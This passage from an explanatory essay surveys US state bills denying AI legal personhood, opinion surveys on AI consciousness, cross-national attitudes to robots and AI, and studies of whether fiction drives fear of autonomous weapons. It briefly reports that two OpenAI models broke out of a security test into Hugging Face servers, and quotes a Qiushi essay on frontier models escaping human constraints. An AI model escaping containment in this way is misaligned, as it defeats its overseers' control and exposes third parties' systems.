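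The fullest record of the bills is *Denying Personhood to AI*, a May 2026 study by Austin Smith, Lucius Caviola and Heather Alexander. Their summary, *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, counts bills in twelve states since 2022, of which four have become law. These are the latest known positions of the main ones:

| State | What the measure does | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Bans personhood for AI, nature, animals and objects | In force since July 2022 |
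| North Dakota | Defines "person" for the state code | Law since April 2023 |
| Utah | Bars government bodies from granting or recognising personhood | Signed March 2024 |
| Tennessee | Leaves AI, software and machines out of "person" | Law since April 2026 |
| Oklahoma | Bans personhood, in terms close to Idaho's | Passed the House, then stalled |
| Ohio | Bans personhood and declares AI nonsentient | In House committee in April 2026 |
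| Missouri | Several bills, some like Ohio's | Two cleared House committees by March 2026; none enacted |
| Wisconsin | Bans personhood and marriage, and denies consciousness | Not enacted |

The four laws differ in strength. Liebman points out that North Dakota's legislators removed the prohibition from their bill and passed a general definition of "person" instead, although AI Frontiers describes all four laws as bans. The original bill would also have denied personhood to corporations and government bodies. Tennessee's law is a definition too. According to the bill-tracking service FastDemocracy, the bill originally defined "human being" and "life" as well, but the enacted version only specifies what "person" excludes. It passed the House 93 to 2 and the Senate 26 to 6.

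Utah's law has survived one challenge. An animal rights group sued in January 2025, and a trial court dismissed the case that May because the court could not properly decide it.

Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*. The last action recorded in LegiList's *HB 3546* was on 21 April, when the bill was eligible for a floor vote. High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reported that by June, Maynard was talking about bringing back new versions of some of his AI ideas.

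### Ohio's House Bill 469

Representative Thaddeus Claggett introduced the most detailed of these bills in September 2025. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* has twelve sections, which do the following:

- **Definitions.** "AI" means any software, machine or system that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, including by following rules. An "owner" is anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates one.
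- **Sentience.** AI systems are "nonsentient entities for all purposes" under state law. They can't be persons, and nobody may consider them conscious or self-aware.
- **Marriage.** An AI system can't marry a human or another AI system.
- **Company office.** It can't be a director, officer or manager.
- **Property.** It can't own anything, including intellectual property and bank accounts. Whatever it produces belongs to the person responsible for it.
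- **Liability.** The owner or user who "directed or employed" the AI is responsible for any harm it causes. A developer may be liable for a defect, but not for a customer's misuse unless someone proves negligence or a design defect. The AI itself can't be liable.
- **Safety.** Owners must supervise systems that could affect people's welfare. Developers, manufacturers and owners must give priority to safety mechanisms, and owners or developers must report serious accidents.
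- **Labels.** Calling a system "aligned" or "ethically trained" doesn't excuse anyone from liability.
- **Parent companies.** A victim can reach a parent company only by proving one of three kinds of abuse, such as deliberately leaving a subsidiary without enough money to pay damages.

The marriage clause has a serious purpose, though late-night television made fun of it. A spouse can often make medical and financial decisions for their partner. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, which had wanted a more measured approach than the Sanders-Casar ban, supported the clause for that reason.

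Claggett's explanation goes well beyond marriage. *What's in Ohio's proposal banning AI personhood* (Evans, 2025) quotes him as wanting to define what "will forever and always be non-sentient". If a donkey could speak, Claggett said, "that does not make the donkey a human". He based the distinction on *imago dei*, the belief that humans are made in God's image. He also wanted courts to say that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

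These two aims are separate in the bill. Its rules on property, company office and liability would work the same if the legislature deleted every word about sentience and consciousness.

The liability rule may also not do what its supporters expect. It stops companies from blaming the machine, but developers still have considerable room to blame the businesses that use their software. Suppose a small shop uses an AI agent to answer customers, and the agent sends out a false and damaging claim about a competitor. The shop can't blame the machine, but the developer can say its software had no defect. The competitor would have to prove otherwise, so the shop will probably pay. Claggett intended something like this, since he told Evans that Ohio wouldn't blame companies for other people's misuse of correct software. Lawyers might argue that the developer is an "owner" too, because the definition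 includes whoever creates the system, and the bill doesn't clearly settle the point.

The bill's definition of AI also needs work. Cory Scott of Cleveland State University, who otherwise found the bill commendable, noted that the definition would cover spellcheck and GPS navigation. Alexander and Simon (2025), in *Ohio's AI personhood ban risks outlawing the future*, ask whether a patient with an AI-driven brain implant could still marry. That reading seems strained, because the bill restricts AI systems, not people who have them implanted. Claggett promised to tighten the definition, but the Ohio House's *House Bill 469* page still showed the bill in committee in April 2026. The bill will lapse when the legislature's two-year session ends this month.

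### Whether existing law already stops companies from blaming the machine

Steinhauser praised the Ohio bill for closing "a dangerous loophole" that lets a company deploy an AI agent and then disclaim responsibility for what the agent did. Smith, Caviola and Alexander reply that the law can already hold several parties responsible for one harm. TechNet, a trade group whose members include leading AI companies, made a similar argument against the bill, saying that product liability law covers negligent or defective design.

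Scott was less confident. He said product liability generally doesn't apply to software because software isn't tangible property. The law professor Michael Froomkin told SAN that it is unclear in some states whether a chatbot is a product or a service, and that the liability rules for the two are very different.

People harmed by AI systems have difficulty proving which human or company was at fault, and a ban on AI personhood doesn't solve that problem. No American court treats an AI system as a person, so a company can't currently transfer its liability to one. Ohio's liability clauses at least address the problem of proof, and a state could pass them without mentioning personhood. Utah and California already have laws against the defence that an AI acted autonomously.

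Some scholars think personhood could make AI systems more accountable. AI Frontiers describes Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein's argument that advanced AI should be able to own property and make contracts. An agent with goals needs money and computing power to pursue them. If it owned these things, a court could take them away when the agent broke the law, so it would have a reason to obey, whether or not it could feel anything. This might help when no human was clearly at fault. But nobody knows whether real systems would respond to fines this way, and the plan gives an AI that is already hard to control a legal way to get rich. AI Frontiers itself says that today's language models probably shouldn't have legal personhood.

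The Regulatory Review's main complaint is that the bans close off options too early. The criticism is fair, though any of these legislatures can repeal its own law. As a compromise, the Review suggests a clause that would end the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. None of the bills it examined includes such a clause.

### Who thinks AI could have experiences

The critics have a stronger argument about consciousness. As Alexander and Simon point out, the law doesn't need to declare that animals feel nothing in order to forbid people to marry them. Whether animals have feelings is a question of fact. A defender could answer that Ohio's bill declares AI nonsentient only for legal purposes, much as the law treats a corporation as a person, but Claggett plainly meant the declaration as a factual claim about machines.

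Few people are as certain as he is. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed 582 AI researchers and a nationally representative sample of 825 American adults in May 2024. By subjective experience they meant having a point of view of one's own, from which to perceive things and feel pleasure or pain. These are the median estimates of the chance that AI systems have it:

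| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| In 2024 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2034 | 25% | 30% |
| By 2100 | 70% | 60% |
| Never | 10% | 25% |

Someone who strictly believes that a machine can never be a person would put the probability of "never" close to 100%. At least half of the public respondents put it at 25% or lower. The average was 37%, so some must have put it much higher. The strict view therefore has supporters, but they are a minority in this sample.

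The answers about responsibility are harder to reconcile with the bills. Large majorities of both groups agreed that an AI system that definitely had experiences should be accountable for its actions, but under Ohio's bill no AI system could ever be liable. Respondents may have meant only that someone should correct or switch off such a system, and they could easily want its maker to pay as well. They were much less supportive of giving it a vote or citizenship, and they supported protecting its welfare far less than protecting animals. The public is therefore close to the bills' sponsors on political rights and disagrees with them mainly about whether a machine could ever have a mind.

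These figures deserve some caution because most people have rarely thought about the question, and respondents were on average only "somewhat confident" in their forecasts. The wording also mattered. Some respondents had to name the year by which the chance would reach 50% and could not answer "never". The median answer in both groups was 2050. Much of the evidence about these laws comes from a small circle of people who oppose them, which is a reason to check their account of the bills against the texts. Caviola worked on this survey, the study of the bills and the AI Frontiers article, and Alexander helped to write three of the critical pieces.

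### Shared belief or copied bills

Smith, Caviola and Alexander report that many of the bills are nearly identical and that they found ample evidence of coordination across state lines. The texts confirm the copying. Missouri's bill, summarised in the Missouri House of Representatives' *AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act*, has the same bans on marriage, property and company office as Ohio's. It also lists the same three labels that don't excuse liability, "aligned", "ethically trained" and "value locked", which two legislators are very unlikely to have chosen independently. Strohacker (2025), in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, notes that Ohio's bill defines "emergent properties" but never uses the term, which looks like a remnant of a longer draft. The Regulatory Review found Utah's list of eleven categories to be denied personhood, including weather, in bills from Washington, South Carolina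 and Missouri.

The study also found little expert input, and the Ohio hearings had little too. The Ohio House's witness list for the bill's three hearings has a cybersecurity specialist, an AI company, two advocacy groups and a trade association, but nobody who appears to study consciousness.

Legislators who copy a model bill may still believe in it. They receive many such bills and choose which ones to introduce, and a sponsor who thinks that rights come from God has an obvious reason to choose this one. The sponsors' reasons also vary much more than the bills' texts. Idaho's sponsor talked about farms, North Dakota's about global elites and Tennessee's about robot executives. The belief that machines aren't people could appeal to all of them, and it would help to explain the lopsided votes in Oklahoma and Tennessee, which were possible only with support from Democrats. The votes split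 by party in Idaho and Utah, where the argument was mostly about nature. Liebman counts 162 Republican votes for the bills and 5 against, and 3 Democratic votes for them and 34 against.

But an easy vote doesn't show that the public asked for the law. No voter currently depends on a chatbot having rights, so a legislator loses almost nothing by denying those rights. When a bill did threaten something voters wanted, their opinion had little effect. The Utah committee heard from a witness that 60% of residents in a poll supported using legal rights for nature to protect the Great Salt Lake, but it still approved the bill by a wide margin.

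## Whether the theories differ from country to country

Most of the people in the studies and debates so far are American or European, and people elsewhere may hold different theories. According to a popular claim, the Frankenstein view is Western because Europeans and Americans know stories about creations that kill their creators, while people in East Asia grew up with friendly robots and don't share the fear. Worldcrunch, an English-language site for international journalism, reported that the idea of a robot strong enough to start killing people "has never crossed anyone's mind" in Japan.

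### The case for a cultural difference

*Who Is Afraid of the Humanoid?*, a 2004 essay by Kaplan, then at Sony's research laboratory in Paris, is the best-known defence of the claim. Kaplan argued that Westerners use machines to understand what a human being is. Once engineers had built pumps, for example, people could explain the heart as a pump. But every new machine also does something that only humans could do before, so people have to find a new answer to what makes them special. A robot that looks and acts human leaves them with very few answers, and building one feels like breaking a taboo. In Kaplan's view, Japanese culture draws a weaker line between the natural and the artificial, so a humanlike robot doesn't threaten people's idea of themselves, and building one is a good way to learn about nature.

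In *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008) added religion and economics to the argument before testing it. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image, so someone who builds a machine in the human image is taking over God's role. (The sponsors of the Ohio and Oklahoma bills relied on similar beliefs.) In Shinto, Japan's original religion, a stone or a tree can have a spirit, so a robot might have one too. In 1928 the Japanese robot builder Makoto Nishimura called artificial humans "nature's grandchildren". Japanese companies also tended to retrain the workers whom robots replaced, while American companies more often dismissed them, which gave Americans a practical reason to dislike robots.

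The argument is plausible, but it relies on old texts and popular comics as evidence of what people believe now. When MacDorman and colleagues interviewed Japanese robotics researchers, many mentioned Shinto as a reason for the country's acceptance of robots, but none admitted to believing that objects have spirits. The comics are also less cheerful than their reputation suggests. In *Astro Boy*, which features the most famous robot in Japanese fiction, a scientist builds the robot to replace his son and then rejects it. The plot resembles that of *Frankenstein*, except that Astro Boy finds a kinder guardian and goes on to fight crime.

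### What people in different countries think of robots

Bartneck, Suzuki and colleagues (2007), in *The influence of people’s culture and prior experiences with Aibo*, gave 467 people from seven countries a questionnaire about robots. Respondents rated 14 statements from 1 to 5. A higher score means a more negative attitude:

| Country | People | Interacting with robots | Robots' influence on society | Emotions in dealing with robots |
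|---|---|---|---|---|
| US | 59 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| UK | 58 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Japan | 135 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Netherlands | 41 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Germany | 109 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.5 |
| China | 44 | 2.2 | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| Mexico | 21 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.3 |

Americans were the least negative about interacting with robots and about robots' influence on society. If the popular claim were right, the Japanese and Chinese would have been. The Japanese were less negative than the Germans about interacting with robots, but so were the British, and the Chinese scored about the same as the Germans. The Japanese had the most negative average on emotions, although the differences there were small.

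These people were not typical of their countries. About half, including 81 of the 135 Japanese, came from online forums for owners and fans of Aibo, Sony's robot dog. Forum members were more positive about robots than the others, which should have made the Japanese look keener on robots than Japanese people generally are.

MacDorman and colleagues compared 479 American academics at Indiana University with 237 Japanese academics at Osaka University. They suspected that people might give the answers their culture expects, so they added a test of reaction times. Participants sorted pictures of robots, humans, weapons and harmless objects by pressing one of two keys. Someone who sorts faster when robots and weapons share a key than when humans and weapons share one presumably associates robots more closely with weapons.

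The Japanese men reported 69% more experiences with robots, such as reading about them or touching one, than the American men did. But both groups preferred people to robots, and their ratings differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale. In the reaction-time test, both groups had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, to about the same degree. Both also associated weapons more with robots than with humans, and the Americans did so slightly more strongly.

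That last difference is the study's best support for the popular claim, but it is weak support, because someone who has seen *The Terminator* and thought it was silly may still press the key a little faster. The participants were also all academics, and 95% of the Japanese participants were men.

Neither study asked people to explain their attitudes. Syrdal, Nomura and colleagues came closer in *Examining the Frankenstein Syndrome*, where they asked 130 people in Britain and 205 in Japan to write in their own words how they felt about humanlike robots becoming widespread, and what robots should and shouldn't do. The researchers then sorted the answers from both countries into the same categories.

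Japanese respondents were more negative than British respondents. Thirty-eight percent of them mentioned harm to people's minds or social lives, such as laziness or unemployment, compared with 13% of the British. Fifty-two percent of the British expressed no negative feeling, compared with 29% of the Japanese.

The answers about forbidden tasks hint at different theories. Among those who named such a task, 71% of the British mentioned work that needs human qualities, such as caring for people or making decisions, compared with 41% of the Japanese. The rest gave answers in a category that included crime and war. The British answers resemble the never-a-person view and the Japanese ones the bad-actors view, and neither set looks much like the Frankenstein view.

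This survey is too weak a basis for a theory of national character. A person who doesn't want a robot nurse may think that robots can't care about patients, or only that nursing should remain a human job. Most respondents were students, and the British sample grew by word of mouth from people who had taken part in robot experiments. Another survey of the two countries, Nomura, Syrdal and Dautenhahn's *Differences on social acceptance of humanoid robots between Japan and the UK*, found the opposite result, with the British more negative overall.

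The scores may not even be comparable between countries. In *The Frankenstein syndrome questionnaire*, Syrdal, Nomura and Dautenhahn found that attitudes were related to one another in a more structured way among Westerners than among the Japanese. If, for example, fear of robots goes with religious objections in one country but not in another, the same total score could represent different sets of beliefs.

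### Worry and trust in the large surveys

All of those studies were about physical robots. Recent surveys about AI are much larger and do find big differences between countries, but the countries don't divide into East and West.

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of people in 25 countries on whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans and Italians were mainly concerned. South Korea had the lowest share, at 16%, which seems to support the popular claim. But Japan (28%) was almost level with Germany (29%), and India (19%) and Israel (21%) were well below both. Pew did not survey China.

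The Korean figure also looks less remarkable next to the other answers. Sixty-one percent of South Koreans were equally concerned and excited, the highest share in any country. In total, 77% were at least as concerned as excited, compared with 82% in Germany, 83% in Japan and 88% in the US. South Koreans differ from Americans mostly in how much excitement accompanies their concern.

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, measured worry and excitement separately. In Japan, 70% were at least moderately worried and 37% were excited. In China, 43% were worried and more than 80% were excited. The gap between these two neighbours, which the popular claim groups together, is larger than any Pew found between an East Asian country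 and a Western one.

Trust shows the same pattern. In China, 68% of people were willing to trust AI, compared with 32% in Germany. But only 28% were willing in Japan, the second-lowest share, just above Finland. South Korea (44%) was close to the US (41%). Wealth seems to predict trust better than region does, since 57% of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI and 39% in advanced ones. Egypt and the United Arab Emirates ranked closest to China.

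Gillespie and colleagues also estimated what predicts trust in AI. Confidence in institutions and existing laws was by far the strongest predictor (0.62 in their model), while concern about risks was a very weak one (−0.08). In Japan and the US, at least half of respondents had little confidence in their government to develop and use AI in the public's interest, while in China a large majority had at least moderate confidence. So Chinese respondents who say they trust AI may mostly be trusting the people in charge of it, or may prefer not to criticise them to a pollster. Either explanation is simpler than ancient attitudes to machines. However, a correlation can't show that confidence in institutions causes trust in AI.

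A similar pattern appears within Western countries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala et al., 2025) draws on a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people each in the US, the UK, France, Germany and Poland. Only 31% were confident that AI would benefit humanity. Women and people on lower incomes were more worried than average, which Trippenbach and colleagues connect to a wider feeling that the system doesn't work for them. The survey didn't include an East Asian country, so it can't test the popular claim. But rich and poor Germans have presumably heard the same stories about monsters, so the stories can't explain why one group worries more.

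Like other polls, these surveys measure how people feel but not why, so they can't show whether folk theories differ. Across the 47 countries, 70% thought AI needed regulating and 76% wanted international rules, but we can't tell their reasons from the surveys. All three surveys also predate the AI incidents of summer 2026.

### The Moral Machine and the German driving rules

The Moral Machine was an online experiment in which visitors chose whom a driverless car should kill when its brakes failed. For example, the car could drive on and kill two pedestrians or swerve into a barrier and kill three passengers. Awad and colleagues, who published the results in *Nature* in 2018, varied nine factors, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. They collected about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

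Overall, visitors preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The researchers grouped 130 countries by how similar their choices were and found three clusters. The Western cluster covered North America and much of Europe, the Eastern included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern included Latin America and France. The preference for saving the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, and the preference for saving humans over animals was weaker in the Southern one.

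These differences are real, but they are about victims, not machines. The clusters also don't fit the story about friendly robots. Saudi Arabia is in the same cluster as Japan, yet MacDorman and colleagues count Islam among the religions with a reason to object to humanlike machines.

Critics also objected that the website forced people to choose between victims, with no option for those who thought the car should ignore age and status. When Bigman and Gray offered that option in a study published in *Nature* in 2020, most people chose it. A person who saves the child over the pensioner because they have to pick one may not want engineers to program that preference into a car. Their choice also doesn't show whether they think rules could make the car safe, or whom they would blame for the crash. The Moral Machine is therefore better evidence of how people rank lives than of what they think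 makes a machine ethical.

A German government commission had already rejected such rankings. Its 20 rules for automated driving, published in 2017, put human life above animals and property, which most visitors to the website would have supported. But the rules prohibited any distinction between potential victims by age, sex or physical or mental condition. The commission allowed programming that generally reduces the number of injuries. It also thought nobody could write satisfactory rules in advance for every real dilemma, so manufacturers should design cars to avoid such dilemmas. Germany included the ban on weighing lives by personal characteristics in its 2021 law on autonomous driving.

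The commission had a good reason not to follow popular preferences, because a state that treats its citizens as equals can hardly license a car programmed to favor some of them over others. Even a perfect survey of German opinion would therefore have been a poor way to predict the country's law.

### Whether laws match national attitudes

If worried publics got stricter laws, one would expect the US to have the strictest and South Korea the most relaxed:

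| Place | Mainly concerned, according to Poushter and colleagues | Willing to trust AI, according to Gillespie and colleagues | Main national rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 50% | 41% | No comprehensive federal law |
| Germany | 29% | 32% | EU AI Act, with bans, duties for high-risk uses and large fines |
| Japan | 28% | 28% | 2025 act to promote AI, with no penalties |
| South Korea | 16% | 44% | Basic act in force since January 2026, with binding duties and small fines |
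| China | not surveyed | 68% | Binding rules on particular services |

Public attitudes toward AI match national laws poorly. South Korea had the least concerned public in Pew's survey but was one of the first countries to pass a general AI law. The law requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI, and to manage risks in sensitive uses such as health care and hiring. Japan had one of the least trusting publics, yet its 2025 law relies mostly on voluntary cooperation. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but the law sets no fines. In China, where people trust AI far more, providers of public chatbots have had to follow binding rules since 2023, including a duty to keep content in line with "core socialist values".

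Five places are too few for a proper test, and governments had other reasons for these choices. South Korea's act is also meant to help the country's AI companies. Japan often prefers guidance to penalties when it regulates new technology. China's chatbot rules have as much to do with controlling political speech as with safety. Officials' goals seem to explain the law better than public fears do in all these cases.

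The theories of danger behind the laws also differ less than the popular claim suggests. The European, South Korean and Chinese rules put duties on companies, as South Korea's robot ethics charter eventually did. None of them forbids building an artificial mind. The EU's voluntary code for the most advanced models comes closer to the popular fear, because it lists loss of control among the risks that companies should assess. But this is a technical risk assessment, which a company in Seoul or Tokyo could adopt without knowing Western stories such as *Frankenstein*.

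### A Chinese warning about losing control

In November 2026 the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, published a warning that could have come from an American AI safety campaign. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"), 青原 (2026) writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The essay adds that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Eleven days later, the journal's website, 求是网 (2026), repeated the passage in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战*, an extract from the essay that covers only the challenges.

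The essay also covers deepfakes, attacks on water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, so it includes something like the bad-actors view as well. But its passage on survival makes the argument about unintended aims, in a country whose people supposedly don't think of machines this way. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, as a burst of intelligence, and that the essay may express the journal's view without signalling a change of policy.

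An earlier warning came in July, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who will take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), a commentary by 钟言 (2026) on *Qiushi*'s website, reported that Americans online had compared the incident to *The Terminator*. It then gave a better explanation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which uses up the earth to do it. It also quoted the AI researcher Yann LeCun's objection that people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines.

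China's government has also taken up the subject. Its AI safety framework warns of a "self-accelerating trend" in AI, according to Thorbecke (2026) in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. The Straits Times (2026), in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, describes Chinese policymakers as having prepared for some of the same risks that worry Anthropic researchers.

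None of this shows what ordinary Chinese people believe. The two *Qiushi* authors write for a Party publication, and the arguments in the July commentary come from a Swedish philosopher, a British-Canadian computer scientist and Elon Musk. The commentary also has a political use, since it blames the Hugging Face incident partly on America's light regulation. But the popular claim is about what people in East Asia can readily imagine, and Chinese officials evidently can readily imagine this. The idea seems to have spread through the international debate among AI researchers, which doesn't depend on a local tradition of monsters.

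The proposed remedies differ more than the accounts of the danger. The November essay calls for early-warning systems, red lines and AI that always remains under human control. It does not propose stopping or slowing development, and it argues that countries should be free to choose how they govern AI. Senator Sanders could agree with nearly everything it says about the danger and still think its proposals fall far short of what that danger obviously requires.

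### The interviews that could settle it

Researchers would have to ask people in several countries the same open questions about their fears to find out whether folk theories differ between countries. Syrdal and colleagues did this with short written answers about humanlike robots. Researchers would learn much more from long interviews about AI, like the ones FrameWorks held with Americans. It would be useful to include Japan, South Korea and China as well as Germany and the US, because researchers who compare Japan with only one Western country can't tell whether a theory is Japanese or shared across East Asia.

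Interviewers would ask what could go wrong with AI and how it would happen, without mentioning robots, films or extinction first. Translators would check that the questions mean the same thing in each language. Coders from every country would then sort all the transcripts using one list of categories, so that a Japanese answer and a German answer with the same reasoning are grouped together. A large survey based on the answers could measure how common each theory is.

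If Kaplan was right, Germans and Americans would say much more often than Japanese people that making a mind is itself a transgression. If confidence in institutions explains the differences, people everywhere would describe similar dangers but disagree about whether anyone will prevent them. The second seems more likely because Japan and China differ so much in trust. China would be the hardest place to test the trust explanation, because people there may not tell an interviewer that they distrust the government to control AI.

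## Whether fiction and news create the theories

The claim that Western monsters explain Western fears assumes that people learn from stories what to fear. Many people in technology and law assume the same. Robert Playter, who ran the robot maker Boston Dynamics, wrote in a statement for US senators that "fearful narratives" such as *The Terminator* should not overshadow the useful things robots do. Some legal scholars go further, arguing that policymakers should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before they support a pause on AI or a licensing system.

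A fear that comes from a film can still be justified. Someone who learned from *Jaws* that sharks bite people, for example, has learned something true. But a legislator would reasonably give less weight to a fear that people absorbed from a film without thinking about it than to one they could defend.

### Two accounts of where the fear comes from

One account is that stories cause the fear. According to cultivation theory, from communication research, people who watch a lot of television gradually come to see the world as television portrays it. Another version is that the brain treats fiction as "synthetic experiences", which train people to think in certain ways much as real experiences do. This seems especially plausible for robots. Most people have met plenty of dogs, so one film about a vicious dog won't change their minds much, but very few have any experience with armed robots to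 weigh against a film about one.

On the other account, people arrive at the fear by reasoning, and stories give them a quick way to express it. Someone who doubts that a machine can tell a soldier from a farmer with a shovel can find an armed machine alarming without having seen a film, but "it'll be like *The Terminator*" is easier to say. Many film robots are friendly, so the ones people mention may depend on what they already think. When OpenAI's models broke out of a security test in July 2026, the comparisons with *The Terminator* came after the event.

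The best-studied case is autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human deciding on each attack. Human Rights Watch published a report against them in 2012 with "killer robots" in its title, and an international campaign to ban them began the following spring. Critics accused the campaigners of using science fiction to scare the public.

### What the words "killer robots" do

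The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested that accusation in 2013. She had the polling firm YouGov ask 1,000 US citizens how they felt about letting machines choose targets. Half read a question in dry military language about weapons, and the other half read about "lethal robots". In a second question, she asked 500 people about a campaign to ban "fully autonomous weapons" and 500 about a campaign to stop "killer robots".

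The wording made almost no difference, and any effect was within the survey's margin of error. A majority opposed the weapons under either wording, and nearly 40% were strongly opposed. Carpenter concluded on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva that the campaigners were channelling a concern people already had. Her results also contradicted some critics who had feared that a comic-book label would make people take the issue less seriously.

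The pattern of opposition also counts against the idea that films frighten uninformed people. According to openDemocracy's *How scared are people of killer robots and why does it matter*, opposition was most concentrated among highly educated people, well-informed people and the military. Men were slightly more likely than women to oppose the weapons.

The wording test, however, can detect the films' influence only if one label reminds people of them more than the other does. In *AI, Human-Machine Interaction, and Autonomous Weapons*, Ford (2020), then a US State Department official, asked who doesn't think of Skynet, the villainous AI of the *Terminator* films, when the subject comes up. He disliked the comparison and blamed activists for it. But if he was right that almost everyone makes it, "fully autonomous weapons" would remind people of the films just as "killer robots" does. Carpenter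 would then have found no difference between the labels even if the films had caused all of the fear.

Arguments had more effect than labels. The political scientist Michael Horowitz found that support for the weapons rose when he presented them as more necessary, for example to protect a country's own soldiers. In Duck of Minerva's *How Not to Measure the Public Conscience* (2016), Carpenter objected that he had tested only scenarios that favoured the weapons. He had not tested civilian deaths, robots "going haywire" or a greater likelihood of war, all of which her own respondents had raised. Horowitz replied in Duck of Minerva's *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) that they agreed on a lot, including that opinion varies with the context people are given. Neither disputed that people respond to reasons. This fits the second account better,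 since someone who had simply picked up a fear from a film would have less reason to change their answer on hearing that the weapons save soldiers.

### The experiment with science fiction fans

Carpenter and Kevin Young then tested the films' effect. They gave a representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of popular films and television series, some about killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons, and half answered afterwards. If thinking about the films makes people more afraid, the first group should have been more opposed to the weapons.

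Across the whole sample, answering the film questions first did not increase opposition to the weapons. The label "killer robots" made no difference either, as in the earlier survey. But people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. The order of the questions had this effect only among the most dedicated fans. In their summary for the political science site Good Authority, Young and Carpenter suggest that a story can affect someone's view of policy only if they are deeply immersed in the genre.

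They also point out that few respondents mentioned science fiction when asked an open question about their reasons. Respondents gave philosophical, moral and tactical objections instead. Other researchers, who ran a survey experiment with 999 US citizens, divide the usual concerns into three kinds: that the weapons are prone to accidents, that nobody can hold a machine responsible for hitting the wrong target, and that letting a machine decide to kill violates human dignity. The worry about responsibility follows directly from the never-a-person view and doesn't depend on the machine rebelling.

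Young and Carpenter's evidence doesn't quite support their conclusion that Americans oppose the weapons mainly because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves. The experiment reminded people of films they had already seen, and such a reminder may have no effect because the films had already shaped their opinions years ago. The open answers have a similar weakness, because people often don't know where their opinions came from. A respondent could have taken the idea of a malfunctioning robot from *RoboCop* at age twelve and now sincerely regard it as a tactical objection.

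The result for dedicated fans is also less certain than the rest. Young and Carpenter randomized who answered the film questions first, but they couldn't randomize who had spent years watching science fiction, and fans may differ from other people in many ways that affect their view of weapons. Fans were also a small subgroup of the 1,000 people surveyed, so the estimate for them is imprecise. The experiment gives fairly good evidence that mentioning killer robots in a news report or a campaign leaflet is unlikely to turn the general public against autonomous weapons.

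### Campaigners and diplomats

For *Rethinking the Political / -Science- / Fiction Nexus* (2016), Carpenter interviewed leading campaigners and observed their events. Practitioners suggested to her that the label was always meant more to get journalists' attention than to frighten anyone, and she thinks it worked. In *Friday Nerd Blegging*, she attributes most of the science fiction framing to journalists and independent bloggers. She also noticed that people on opposite sides used science fiction jokes to ease tension in arguments and to feel part of the same nerdy group.

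Although the campaigners wanted nothing to do with films, they sometimes invoked science fiction themselves. Her article's bibliography lists "Robocop Hits the Right Messages", from the campaign's own website in February 2014, and "Science Fiction May Become Reality with Killer Robots", from Human Rights Watch three months later. But using a film for publicity doesn't mean the idea came from the film, and interviews with campaigners can't show what their readers took from such publicity.

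Governments that want the weapons can use the same films. Tom Watts and Ingvild Bode compared the stories in the first two *Terminator* films with what the United States submitted in writing to the UN talks on autonomous weapons between 2014 and 2022. They published the results in *Cooperation and Conflict* in 2023. In the first film a machine comes to kill a woman, but in the second a reprogrammed machine of the same model protects her son. Watts and Bode call this second figure a "machine guardian", and found three of its qualities in the American statements:

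- it protects people from physical harm
- it carries out the commands of human decision-makers
- it uses force with superhuman accuracy

In the second film, the boy orders the machine not to kill anyone, and it shoots at a crowd of police without killing any of them. An American diplomat described something similar when arguing that autonomy would reduce civilian casualties.

The resemblance is real but doesn't show that the diplomats got the argument from Hollywood. Armed forces have praised precision weapons for decades, and a government that wanted to keep its options open would have made this case even without films about robots. The study is a bigger problem for the simple version of the first account. If people can draw arguments both for and against the weapons from the same two films, seeing the films can't by itself explain which side someone takes.

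ICDS (2018), an Estonian think tank, quotes Paul Scharre, who has written a book about autonomous weapons, asking whether people would fear them if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films. Nobody can observe a history without the films, but researchers could look for people who have never seen or heard of them. Such people are presumably hard to find.

### The decision in Geneva

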